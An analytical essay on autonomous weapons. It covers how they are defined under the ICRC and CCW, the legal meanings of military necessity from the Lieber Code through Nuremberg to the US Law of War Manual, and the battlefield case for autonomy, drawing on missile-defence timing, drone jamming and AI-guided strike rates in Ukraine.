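# Military necessity as a justification for autonomous weapons, and the risk of escalation

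## What autonomous weapons are and which rules of war apply to them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces that want such weapons say that war now requires them. Alexander Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists their attractions as speed, reach, the ability to keep working when the radio link to an operator fails, and relief for armies short of soldiers. Opponents answer that military need does not make a weapon lawful, and that machines that choose their own targets would endanger civilians and make wars harder to contain.

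States have argued about this in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that the weapons had large advantages. The conference met in November and, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), agreed to two more years of work but not to negotiations on binding rules.

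### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, offers the most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has switched it on, it can "select and engage one or more targets" with no further human involvement. Engaging a target means applying force to it.

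A weapon can meet this definition without any artificial intelligence (AI). Landmines do, because they explode under whoever steps on them, and so do some of the guns that defend warships. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, gives the example of the Phalanx, which the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states have adopted. It belongs to a family of radar-guided guns, in service since the early 1980s, that detect and fire on incoming threats.

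An autonomous weapon's sensors measure something in its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. Software, or a simple fuse in a mine, then compares the measurement with a target profile, a general description of the kind of target the weapon should attack. A profile might be the radar signature of a class of missile, or the outline and direction of travel of a type of armoured vehicle. If the measurement matches the profile, the weapon strikes.

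People write the target profile and decide where and when to switch the weapon on, but the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike. The user therefore knows what kind of object the weapon will attack, but usually not which one, when, or exactly where. How much this matters depends on the profile. The ICRC points out that a weapon set to react to the sonar signature of a particular military submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

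States had no agreed wording of their own for what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system until 4 September 2026, when the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a report. Paragraph 25 describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and must do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines this wording.

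This is close to the ICRC's definition, but paragraph 25 includes a test of lethality and the ICRC's version does not. Belgium objected during the talks that the test might leave out weapons that are not built to kill. The practical gap is smaller than it looks, because the test depends on what a system can do. Before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the designer's purpose and the system's main function are irrelevant, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon that can kill therefore meets the test even when it is used to destroy an empty radar post.

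The harder distinction is between a specific target and a type of target. Under a sub-paragraph of paragraph 25, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that a particular formation identified by personnel counts as a specific group, but a category from which the machine picks objects does not. Norway's delegate had offered plainer examples earlier in the week, in a session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026): a vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and "that convoy" of tanks on that road is a specific group, but "enemy vehicle" is only a class.

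Sari doubts that the text settles as much as it seems to. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", so a weather station passing data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several launchers may fire, the components that make up the weapon can change from one attack to the next. In den Bosch thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one. The paragraph is also without prejudice to future understandings, so states can revisit the matter.

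### Where the person stands

Three arrangements often appear in public debate under the single name of "killer robots", and the legal questions differ for each.

With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video feed, picks the target and fires. Software may help fly the aircraft or hold a lock on an object the pilot has marked, but neither function makes the drone an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian civilians have described drones hunting them on their way to shops and schools. Those drones were still under remote human control, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

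A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. Outlook India (2026) cites the Israeli military's data-processing tools, which help analysts cross-reference intelligence about possible targets. The military says human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The software does not fire weapons, so neither the ICRC's definition nor paragraph 25 is meant to cover it.

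*Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes how the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, selects its own target. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The weapon finds the particular radar, but people decided beforehand that hostile radars are fair targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be.

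Some cases are hard to assign to one of these arrangements. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India reports that an investigation by *The New York Times* found that operators had steered the drone towards the station and that onboard software had then picked out a precise target, apparently propane tanks. The finding rests on recovered wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian officers and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. Even if every detail is right, the classification is uncertain. People had determined a specific target if the station was the target and the software only chose where to hit it. But if the software was free to attack whatever it recognised on arrival, the drone had selected the target.

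Soldiers and officials often describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon will attack by itself but a supervisor can watch and stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if nobody intervenes between activation and strike, as with a mine after it has been laid. These are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India notes, and they do not exactly match the definitions of autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can call off an attack. Such a weapon has a person on the loop but is still autonomous, because it can fire without a further decision from that person.

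Having a person in the loop does not guarantee much thought. In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran, and cites the campaign as a sign of how much AI is now used to generate targets. That is about one target every minute and a half around the clock, though many teams would have shared the work. In the same article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks what supervision would keep an operator from rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations. The Geneva talks hardly address that question because they cover only weapons that select and engage targets.

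### Three duties in every attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Its general rules apply to them as they do to a rifle or a bomber, and three duties matter most.

*Distinction* means attacking only military targets. Civilians may not be attacked except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds or sickness may not be attacked either. An object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets both conditions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a military target while it carries troops to the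 front but not once it has returned to its ordinary route. Firing without being able to direct the attack at a specific military target also breaches the duty of distinction.

*Proportionality* applies when the target is lawful but the attack is likely to harm civilians as well. The attacker must not proceed if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected from the attack. There is no formula for this comparison. It depends on who is near the target when the weapon arrives and how much military advantage attacking it would bring that day. For example, destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage when a division is about to cross it, but very little a week later.

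*Precautions* are practical steps to reduce harm to civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit this harm, and, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these steps. Turkey, which has not joined the treaty, accepted the 2026 report on the understanding that the report adds nothing to states' existing obligations.

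All three duties depend on facts about a particular target at a particular time, which the user of an autonomous weapon lacks when activating it. The ICRC concludes that a commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That is realistic only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. The ICRC thinks it is hardly realistic against people, since a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it can produce similar sensor readings. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found. Knowing that rocket launchers are military targets does not show that the thing in front of the sensor is a launcher, "rather than an ice-cream van". Sari therefore thinks the machine must do some of the checking, if it can do so well enough. The ICRC and Sari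 differ over who may carry out the legal assessment, but both accept that the duties bind the people who send the weapon.

### Two bodies of law, two kinds of necessity

These duties are part of *jus in bello*, the law on how parties fight, and they bind the victim of an invasion as strictly as the invader. A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force in the first place. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation.

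"Necessity" has different meanings in the law on resorting to force and the law of war. In the law on resorting to force, it is a condition of self-defence, which requires that the state had no reasonable way of stopping the attack except force. In the law of war, military necessity concerns particular measures in a war already under way, and it covers only measures that the law of war does not forbid. "Proportionality" also has a different meaning in the law on resorting to force, where lawyers weigh the scale of a state's whole response against what it needs to repel the attack, rather than counting the civilians near one target.

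It is easy to confuse the two meanings of necessity when arguing about autonomous weapons. A country fighting off an invasion may have the right to go to war and no alternative to doing so, but that alone does not permit it to release a weapon that cannot tell army trucks from civilian ones. A country can also fight an illegal war with a weapon that never hits anything but warships.

The separation also limits what the Geneva process can address. States narrowed the scope of the September 2026 text from international law as a whole to the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Fears that autonomous weapons might make wars more frequent or larger mostly concern decisions that the law of war does not govern.

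### Starting a war and widening one

That fear has two parts, and the first concerns the threshold for conflict, the point at which leaders judge that the benefits of using force outweigh the drawbacks. This is a political judgement, and the resulting use of force may be lawful or unlawful. A government that would not risk a pilot's life to bomb a depot across the border might send an uncrewed aircraft.

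The other part concerns escalation, which is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a point that at least one party regards as critical. Writing about nuclear war in 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguish three kinds of escalation. The same division works for conflicts that stay well short of nuclear war.

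- *Deliberate* escalation is the kind a state intends. A government that is losing a conventional war uses a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's offensive.
- *Inadvertent* escalation follows from an act that a state intended, with an effect it did not foresee. A state launches a cyberattack on a satellite to hamper its enemy's conventional forces, but the satellite also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy responds as though its deterrent were under attack.
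- *Accidental* escalation begins with an act that was itself a mistake or that nobody authorised. An armed drone guarding a border takes a neighbour's patrol aircraft for a missile and shoots it down, and the neighbour retaliates.

With autonomous weapons, it can be hard to tell an accident from inadvertent escalation, because a commander deliberately activates the weapon but does not choose the particular strike. The useful test is whether the weapon did what its users wanted. If it misidentifies a passenger jet as a bomber and destroys it, the strike is an accident. If it destroys an air-defence radar as planned, and the radar turns out to have been part of the enemy's nuclear warning network, the resulting escalation is inadvertent. Better target recognition would help to prevent the accident but might not prevent the inadvertent escalation.

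## What military necessity permits and forbids

Military necessity is the principle that a party to a war may take the measures it needs to defeat the enemy, provided the law of war does not forbid them. Lawyers use the principle to permit acts that would be crimes in peacetime, to condemn violence that achieves nothing, and to allow exceptions to the few rules that mention necessity by name. Proving necessity in one of these senses does not prove it in the others.

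### A permission inside the law

The classic definition of military necessity dates from the American Civil War, when Union generals disagreed about how to treat Southern civilians. Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026) describes how Major General John Pope ordered troops to live off the population and to retaliate against it for sabotage without proof that any particular person had taken part. Pope also threatened to execute rebel sympathisers found within Union lines. He believed that military necessity justified these measures.

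President Lincoln issued rules for the Union army on 24 April 1863. They became known as the Lieber Code after their main author, the German-born jurist Francis Lieber. The Code was a national order, not a treaty, but according to the Library of Congress' *The Lieber Code* (2018), other countries adopted similar rules and the Code became a template for the first international efforts to write down the law of war.

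Article 14 of Lieber's *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States* limits military necessity to measures that are both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and "lawful according to the modern law and usages of war". An unlawful measure therefore does not qualify, however badly an army needs it.

Within those bounds, article 15 allows armies to kill armed enemies, destroy property, block roads and withhold food. They may also harm other people where the fighting makes this "incidentally unavoidable". An army may therefore shell an enemy battalion without showing that it faces an emergency. Article 16 lists what necessity never permits, including cruelty, revenge, torture to extract confessions, poison and the wanton devastation of a district.

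Some of what Lieber thought lawful is shocking now. Article 17 allowed an army to starve unarmed enemies as well as armed ones if this made them submit sooner. Under article 18, if the commander of a besieged town expelled civilians to save food, the besieging army could drive them back in to hasten the surrender. Lieber reasoned in article 29 that "sharp wars are brief." States have since withdrawn much of this permission, and Additional Protocol I now bans the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare. The same definition of military necessity therefore permits less than it did in Lieber's time, because it depends on what the rest of the law forbids.

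### A limit on pointless violence

The idea that necessity also restrains armies is older than the Code. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, traces it through the eighteenth-century writers Emer de Vattel and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who both held that war gives no right to violence beyond what its purpose requires.

States first applied this reasoning to a particular weapon in 1868. In 1863, Russian military authorities had invented a bullet that exploded against hard surfaces, for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to explode against soft ones too, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. The new version would have burst inside a human body. Russia proposed an international military commission, which met in St Petersburg and agreed to renounce explosive or incendiary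 projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

The ICRC's text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* sets out the argument. The only legitimate object of states in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and disabling as many soldiers as possible is enough to do that. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that object, so using them is contrary to the laws of humanity. An ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, so the explosion adds only suffering.

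The ICRC's speech *140th Anniversary of the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2008) draws two lessons from the Declaration. The first is that states banned a weapon before anyone had used it in battle. The second is that they wrote of the point at which the necessities of war "ought to yield" to humanity, which the speaker considered fundamentally different from today's talk of balancing the two. The second lesson is less secure, because the Declaration's closing clause, on future inventions, refers to *conciliating* necessity with humanity, which is much closer to a balance.

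The limit forbids only suffering that brings no military gain, so a weapon that causes terrible injuries may be allowed if it is useful enough. An autonomous weapon that kills with an ordinary explosive charge does not violate the limit merely because software chose the target.

### An exception that a rule must name

Most rules of war do not mention necessity. For example, Article 23 of the regulations attached to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbids armies to use poison or to declare that they will take no prisoners, with no exception to either ban. But paragraph (g) of the article, which forbids them to destroy or seize enemy property, makes an exception for cases "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war".

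A retreating army may blow up an enemy bridge to hold off its pursuers, but it may not poison the wells it leaves behind, even if poison would delay the pursuit for longer.

The states that wrote later treaties also decided in advance where a party could invoke military necessity. *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2010) gives several examples, including a 1954 convention that protects cultural property but lets a state waive the protection when military necessity "imperatively requires" it.

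Lawyers disagree about how much the word "imperatively" adds. In *Prosecutor v. Katanga*, the International Criminal Court held that the exception applies only when there is no alternative to destroying the property. Jeffrey Lovitky, a former US Army lawyer, rejects this in the Lieber Institute's *Article 23(g) Imperative Military Necessity Imposes No Higher Standard* (2025). Lovitky argues that commanders nearly always have some alternative, so a literal test would make the exception almost useless. It could also lead to deaths, because a commander forbidden to demolish a bridge for defence might have to attack instead. Lovitky would accept a test of no *reasonable* alternative, but adds that an option is reasonable only if it would achieve the military purpose with comparable effectiveness.

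Lovitky is right that a literal test would be unworkable, but the proposed replacement is very permissive. If only an equally effective option counts as an alternative, an army can call its most effective option necessary almost every time. The same reasoning applied to weapons would make nearly any improvement in performance a military necessity.

### The claim that necessity overrides the rules

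Some German writers before the First World War went much further than reading one exception broadly. They held that *Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier*, which Finabel (2026), a European organisation for army cooperation, translates as "The necessities of war take precedence over the rules of war". Schmitt explains that the doctrine let an army break the law when this was the only way to escape severe danger, or when obeying it might put the aims of the whole war at risk.

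A government would struggle to justify to its own people losing a war because it obeyed a rule, and the doctrine of military necessity addresses that difficulty. But the American jurist Percy Bordwell objected in 1908 that a liberal reading of the doctrine would soon displace the laws of war altogether. Any army in serious trouble could invoke necessity, and such armies are the most tempted to break the rules.

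Hayashi argues in *Contextualizing Military Necessity* that a general cannot plead military necessity to justify breaking a rule that makes no exception for it. States had already "accounted for" necessity when they wrote the rules, and where they included no exception, they had decided that necessity should not prevail, so accepting the general's plea would count it twice.

The United States Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried ten senior German officers for crimes in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway (*In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)*, 1948). The officers had invoked necessity to justify killing innocent civilians and destroying towns and villages. The judges accepted that necessity permits any amount and kind of force to make the enemy submit with the least expenditure of time, life and money, but only within the laws of war. They ruled that "Military necessity or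 expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules." The Hague articles that protect the lives and property of people under occupation contain no exception for necessity, so the officers could not claim one. The judges convicted eight of the ten.

In the same judgment, however, the tribunal held that an occupying army could shoot hostages as a last resort, under strict conditions, because no treaty forbade it. The judges called the practice barbarous and thought an international agreement to ban it was badly overdue, but they did not believe they had the power to make the rule themselves. States banned hostage-taking the following year, in the Fourth Geneva Convention.

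The tribunal thus did not let necessity override written rules, but it accepted necessity more readily where it found no written rule. This is relevant to autonomous weapons, which have no treaty of their own. However, the Martens Clause, a passage in the preamble to the Hague Convention, keeps people in cases that the treaties do not cover under the protection of established custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Schmitt concludes that the absence of an express rule does not always mean that military necessity justifies an act.

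Nobody of standing defends Kriegsraison under that name today, but a related argument survives. In January 2002 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, advised President Bush that the war on terrorism was a new kind of war, and that this made the Geneva Convention's strict limits on questioning prisoners obsolete. Schmitt, who usually defends military freedom of action against humanitarian organisations, thought this reasoning damaged the law more than anything those organisations had done. States may decide that a rule no longer suits modern war and negotiate a new one, but an army may not make that decision for itself by ignoring the rule.

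### What the commander knew

Lothar Rendulic, a defendant at Nuremberg, successfully pleaded necessity. He commanded a German army that retreated from Finland into northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. Soviet troops were pursuing it and could advance by several land routes or land from the sea. In mid-October Berlin recalled the army's four best mountain divisions, which cut its strength by about half. Extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

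Rendulic's troops removed the population of the province of Finnmark and then destroyed its housing, roads, bridges, ports and communications. The Soviet forces did not follow as far as the Germans had expected. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the evidence could well show the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but they acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they were "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

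Two features of the case limit how widely it applies. First, the charge concerned property, for which article 23(g) makes an exception. The same honest mistake would not have excused Rendulic for breaking a rule that contains no exception. Second, the standard was partly objective, because the facts had to be capable of supporting the decision after a commander had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". On the separate issue of whether captured resistance fighters had the rights of soldiers, the tribunal warned that a commander may not ignore obvious facts.

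The rule against judging commanders in hindsight makes the timing of their decisions important. A soldier firing a rifle knows roughly what is in front of the muzzle, but the person responsible for an autonomous weapon's attack may have made the last decision an hour earlier, and can be judged only on what was known then. A commander who had little information when activating the weapon can more easily show good faith, which is an awkward result if the weapon's design caused the lack of information.

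### Must soldiers use the least force that works?

The tribunal's judgment settled that necessity cannot excuse breaking a rule, but lawyers still disagree about whether a lack of necessity can make an otherwise lawful attack unlawful.

Schmitt's *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* recounts that in 2003 the ICRC began a project with about forty experts on when civilians who join the fighting lose their protection from attack. The experts could not agree, and in 2009 the ICRC issued the result as its own view in the *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, written by its legal adviser Nils Melzer.

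Section IX of the Guidance caused the most argument. It limits the force an army may use even against people it may lawfully attack, such as enemy soldiers. In the passage Schmitt quotes, that force "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances. The Guidance adds that killing an adversary where there is manifestly no need for lethal force would defy basic notions of humanity.

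Suppose a patrol comes upon an unarmed enemy soldier, alone and far from help, whom it could capture without risk. Under Section IX the patrol should capture the soldier, but under the traditional view it may shoot unless the soldier surrenders or is already out of action.

Schmitt, who had taken part in the project, defends the traditional view. On this view, the law already deals with needless killing by forbidding armies to refuse quarter or to attack anyone who has surrendered. States took necessity into account when they made those rules, so it does not impose an additional prohibition. Schmitt also objects that Section IX shifts a burden onto the wrong person, since an enemy who wants to live can surrender. W. Hays Parks, a lawyer at the US Defense Department, likewise denied that the law imposes a general duty to use the least force necessary. Parks had advised on the subject for many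 years and did much to shape legal doctrine on it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*.

The critics' position is the stronger account of existing law. The ICRC itself wrote that its recommendations did not try to change binding rules and reflected its "institutional position" on how to interpret them. Hayashi reaches a result similar to Schmitt's by a different argument: if necessity cannot make a forbidden act lawful, then the absence of necessity cannot make a permitted act unlawful without a rule prohibiting it.

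The critics' case also has weak points. Schmitt writes that states have rejected any duty to capture before wounding and to wound before killing, but the military lawyers the essay names as critics of the Guidance all wrote in a personal capacity. Schmitt also admits to once believing that necessity limits military operations, and notes that a 1976 US Air Force manual took the same view, so the idea that armies should not kill without need did not originate with humanitarian lawyers in Geneva.

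An army that sends an explosive drone instead of a patrol has already given up the chance of capture when the encounter begins. The army might have to defend that choice on the ICRC's view, but not on Schmitt's, as long as the target was lawful and had not surrendered.

### How the United States defines necessity

The US Defense Department sides with the critics in its Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015. The Manual defines military necessity as the principle justifying all measures needed to defeat the enemy as quickly and efficiently as possible, unless the law of war prohibits them. Lovitky's article for the Lieber Institute explains that the Manual does not confine necessity to "only what is actually necessary in the prevailing circumstances". An army may do more than the immediate situation strictly requires if this helps to end the war promptly and efficiently. This is close to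 Lieber's belief that short, hard wars are kinder than long ones.

The Manual requires only that the destruction of property under article 23(g) have "some reasonable connection" with overcoming enemy forces. The phrase also appears in the Hostages judgment, but shortly after a statement that necessity must *imperatively* demand the destruction, so both sides of the argument over article 23(g) can quote the same paragraph.

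The American definition still has a firm limit. Schmitt quotes a draft of the Manual, which stated that where a rule contains an express prohibition, "neither military necessity nor any other rationale of necessity may override that prohibition". The United States and the ICRC therefore agree that necessity cannot excuse breaking the law, but they disagree about how much force an army may use within the law and which civilians count as taking part in the fighting. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, examines the second dispute by comparing the Manual with the Guidance.

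### Indispensable, advantageous and convenient measures

People use "necessary" for claims of very different strength. Suppose a retreating army holds a bridge in enemy territory and wants to stop a pursuing column from crossing before morning.

- Blowing up the bridge is *indispensable* if nothing else the army has could stop the column in time.
- It is *advantageous* if artillery could also stop the column, but demolition would free the guns for use elsewhere.
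- It is merely *convenient* if the column has already turned back and the commander would rather not leave a guard at the bridge.

Under the International Criminal Court's strict reading of article 23(g), the army may destroy the bridge only if doing so is indispensable. The Manual's looser test would probably also allow it if destroying the bridge is advantageous. Neither reading allows destruction for convenience. The Nuremberg judges complained that the German officers had confused necessity with "convenience and strategical interests".

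An army may still act out of convenience if the act is lawful, and the same judges found no fault with such acts. It may choose one lawful route over another because the road is better, without having to show that it needed to. It has to show more than convenience only when it relies on a rule that requires necessity.

The duties of distinction and proportionality depend on yet another measure, military advantage. An attack can satisfy both duties without being indispensable. If a government shows that autonomous weapons are faster or cheaper, it has shown an advantage. That may be a good reason to buy them, but it does not show that the army needs them or release the army from any rule.

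### Three questions about an autonomous weapon

A government that cites military need to defend an autonomous weapon could be making any of three claims, and each calls for a different comparison.

1. *Was the attack necessary?* This compares attacking with not attacking, or with dealing with the threat in some other way.
2. *Was this weapon necessary for it?* This compares the weapon with the others that could have reached the target in time.
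3. *Was it necessary to remove the human decision?* This compares the weapon acting alone with the same weapon waiting for a person to approve the target.

These questions test the claim that war requires autonomy, but they do not fully determine whether an attack is legal. An attack may be lawful without being strictly necessary, and a necessary attack is unlawful if it breaches the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions. The answers must also be based on what the commander knew at the time.

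Saxon argues that a person should decide when military necessity and humanity conflict, because the choice involves values. People need not be involved, in Saxon's view, in tasks that depend on automatic and instinctive behaviour, such as close-quarters combat. The distinction is useful, but some engagements fall on both sides of it. An attack may leave only seconds to react and still involve a hard choice, for example when a family is sheltering beside the target. The lack of time may explain why no person made the decision, but it does not make the decision easier for a machine.

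Suppose a rocket launcher hidden in a wood is firing on a town, and only destroying it will stop the rockets in time. The attack is necessary. The defenders have no guns or aircraft within range, only an explosive drone that can find and strike launchers by itself, so using the drone is necessary too. But it isn't necessary to let the drone choose the target without the operator, because its video link is working, the launcher takes several minutes to reload, and the operator could check the picture and approve the strike in ten seconds.

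## The battlefield case for autonomy: speed, jamming and scarce soldiers

Armed forces give four reasons for letting a weapon attack without waiting for a person. Some threats arrive too fast, jamming cuts drones off from their operators, soldiers are scarce and their lives are at risk, and modern wars produce more targets than people can examine. These problems are real, but many of them come from flying the weapon or sorting the data, which a machine can do while a person still picks the target.

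### Missiles that arrive before anyone can decide

Warships and armoured vehicles carry defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically. Warships use close-in weapon systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that fires when its radar readings match the profile of an attacking missile. A tank may carry a smaller equivalent, an active protection system, which detects an approaching rocket and destroys or deflects it just before it hits.

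The time available for a decision is the distance an incoming missile has to cover divided by its speed. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, roughly where one flying just above the waves comes over the horizon. The ship must destroy it at least 1 kilometre out, and the missile flies at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound.

(25,000 m − 1,000 m) ÷ 850 m/s ≈ 28 seconds

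If an operator needs 10 seconds to look at each missile on the screen and approve an interception, they can approve only two in the 28 seconds before impact. Eight missiles arriving together would need 80 seconds. In practice the operator has less than 28 seconds, because the radar takes time to confirm what it has found and the shells or interceptor take time to fly out.

A ship could seat eight operators, but they would have to agree within the few seconds available who was dealing with which missile, and they would have to be ready day and night. Extra people would not help a tank, because a rocket fired from 200 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in one second.

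With automatic fire, the crew makes its decision earlier. Before switching the system on, it judges that anything approaching above a certain speed, on a certain course and in certain waters is a missile. That judgement is fairly safe because little else fits the description. The ICRC notes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present.

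A propeller-driven drone is much slower. At 50 metres a second, it takes 480 seconds to cover the same 24 kilometres, long enough for one operator to make 48 decisions. A government therefore needs a justification other than the speed of modern war for firing at such drones automatically.

Faster drones are narrowing that margin. In the last full week of November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones at Ukraine, 1,126 of them jet-powered, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* (2026). Ukrainian forces stopped 77% of the jet-powered drones and 91% of the rest. Speed makes a drone harder to stop, but these figures do not show that waiting for a person's approval let the jet-powered drones through. A slow interceptor will miss a jet-powered drone even if someone launches it immediately. The Strategist reports that Ukraine has responded with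 faster interceptors that use AI to steer the final approach.

Ukraine still keeps a person in the process. The operator of the interceptor drones that its defence ministry described in June 2026 selects the target and orders the attack, and the drone does most of the rest, Outlook India reports. In Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026), Ukrainian security official Davyd Aloian says he hopes that "one day" about ten people will approve every interception in the country.

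Russia's raid on the night of 28 November, which involved 140 drones, offers a test of Aloian's ambition. If all the drones had come within range at once, each of ten approvers would have faced 14 decisions, or 140 seconds of work. This is well within the 480 seconds that a slow drone allows, but a jet flying at, say, 150 metres a second would allow only 160. A raid twice as large at that speed would need about 20 approvers, and the ten extra people would be a small expense for a country at war.

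### Drones that lose their operators

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show video from its camera. The drone sends this video and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Hills and buildings can also block the link, which often weakens as the drone dives towards the ground.

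Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew first-person-view (FPV) drones with a Ukrainian team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that, by his count, 43% of the team's sorties hit their target and enemy jamming brought down 31%. The success rate falls to 20 to 30% when he includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

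Onboard guidance is meant to save drones that lose their link near the end of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software then finds the marked object in each new camera image and steers to keep it in view until impact, even if the pilot can no longer see anything. One such module, the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres according to RBC-Ukraine, and for the last 500 to 1,000 metres according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A pilot who had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away told Pavlov and Hunder (Reuters, November 2025) that the strike would have been impossible without this kind of help.

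The most widely quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It puts the success rate at 10 to 20% without autonomous guidance and 70 to 80% with it, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the success rate, or about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

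The benefit of guidance depends heavily on the success rate without it, however. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put that rate at 30 to 50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots, according to The Christian Science Monitor. At the 43% that Jajcay recorded, a hit already takes only 2.3 drones on average, and guidance would raise the success rate less than twofold. Jajcay's count also gives a rough ceiling of 74%, which the team would have reached if guidance had saved every drone that enemy jammers brought down and all of them had hit. The real gain would have been smaller, because software cannot lock on to a target if the pilot loses contact before seeing it.

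The 2026 figures are better evidence of how widely Ukraine uses AI guidance than of how often guided drones hit. The Fourth Law told Defense One that its module makes a hit four times more likely, but that is a manufacturer's claim about its own product. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2024, and that the armed forces probably wanted it on half of the drones they bought in 2025. In September 2026 the defence ministry announced that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*.

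Some front-line users are less impressed. A Ukrainian drone commander told CEPA, a think tank on European security, that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check what it has locked on to. A soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it coped badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. Such complaints go out of date quickly. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that guidance has largely solved the problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

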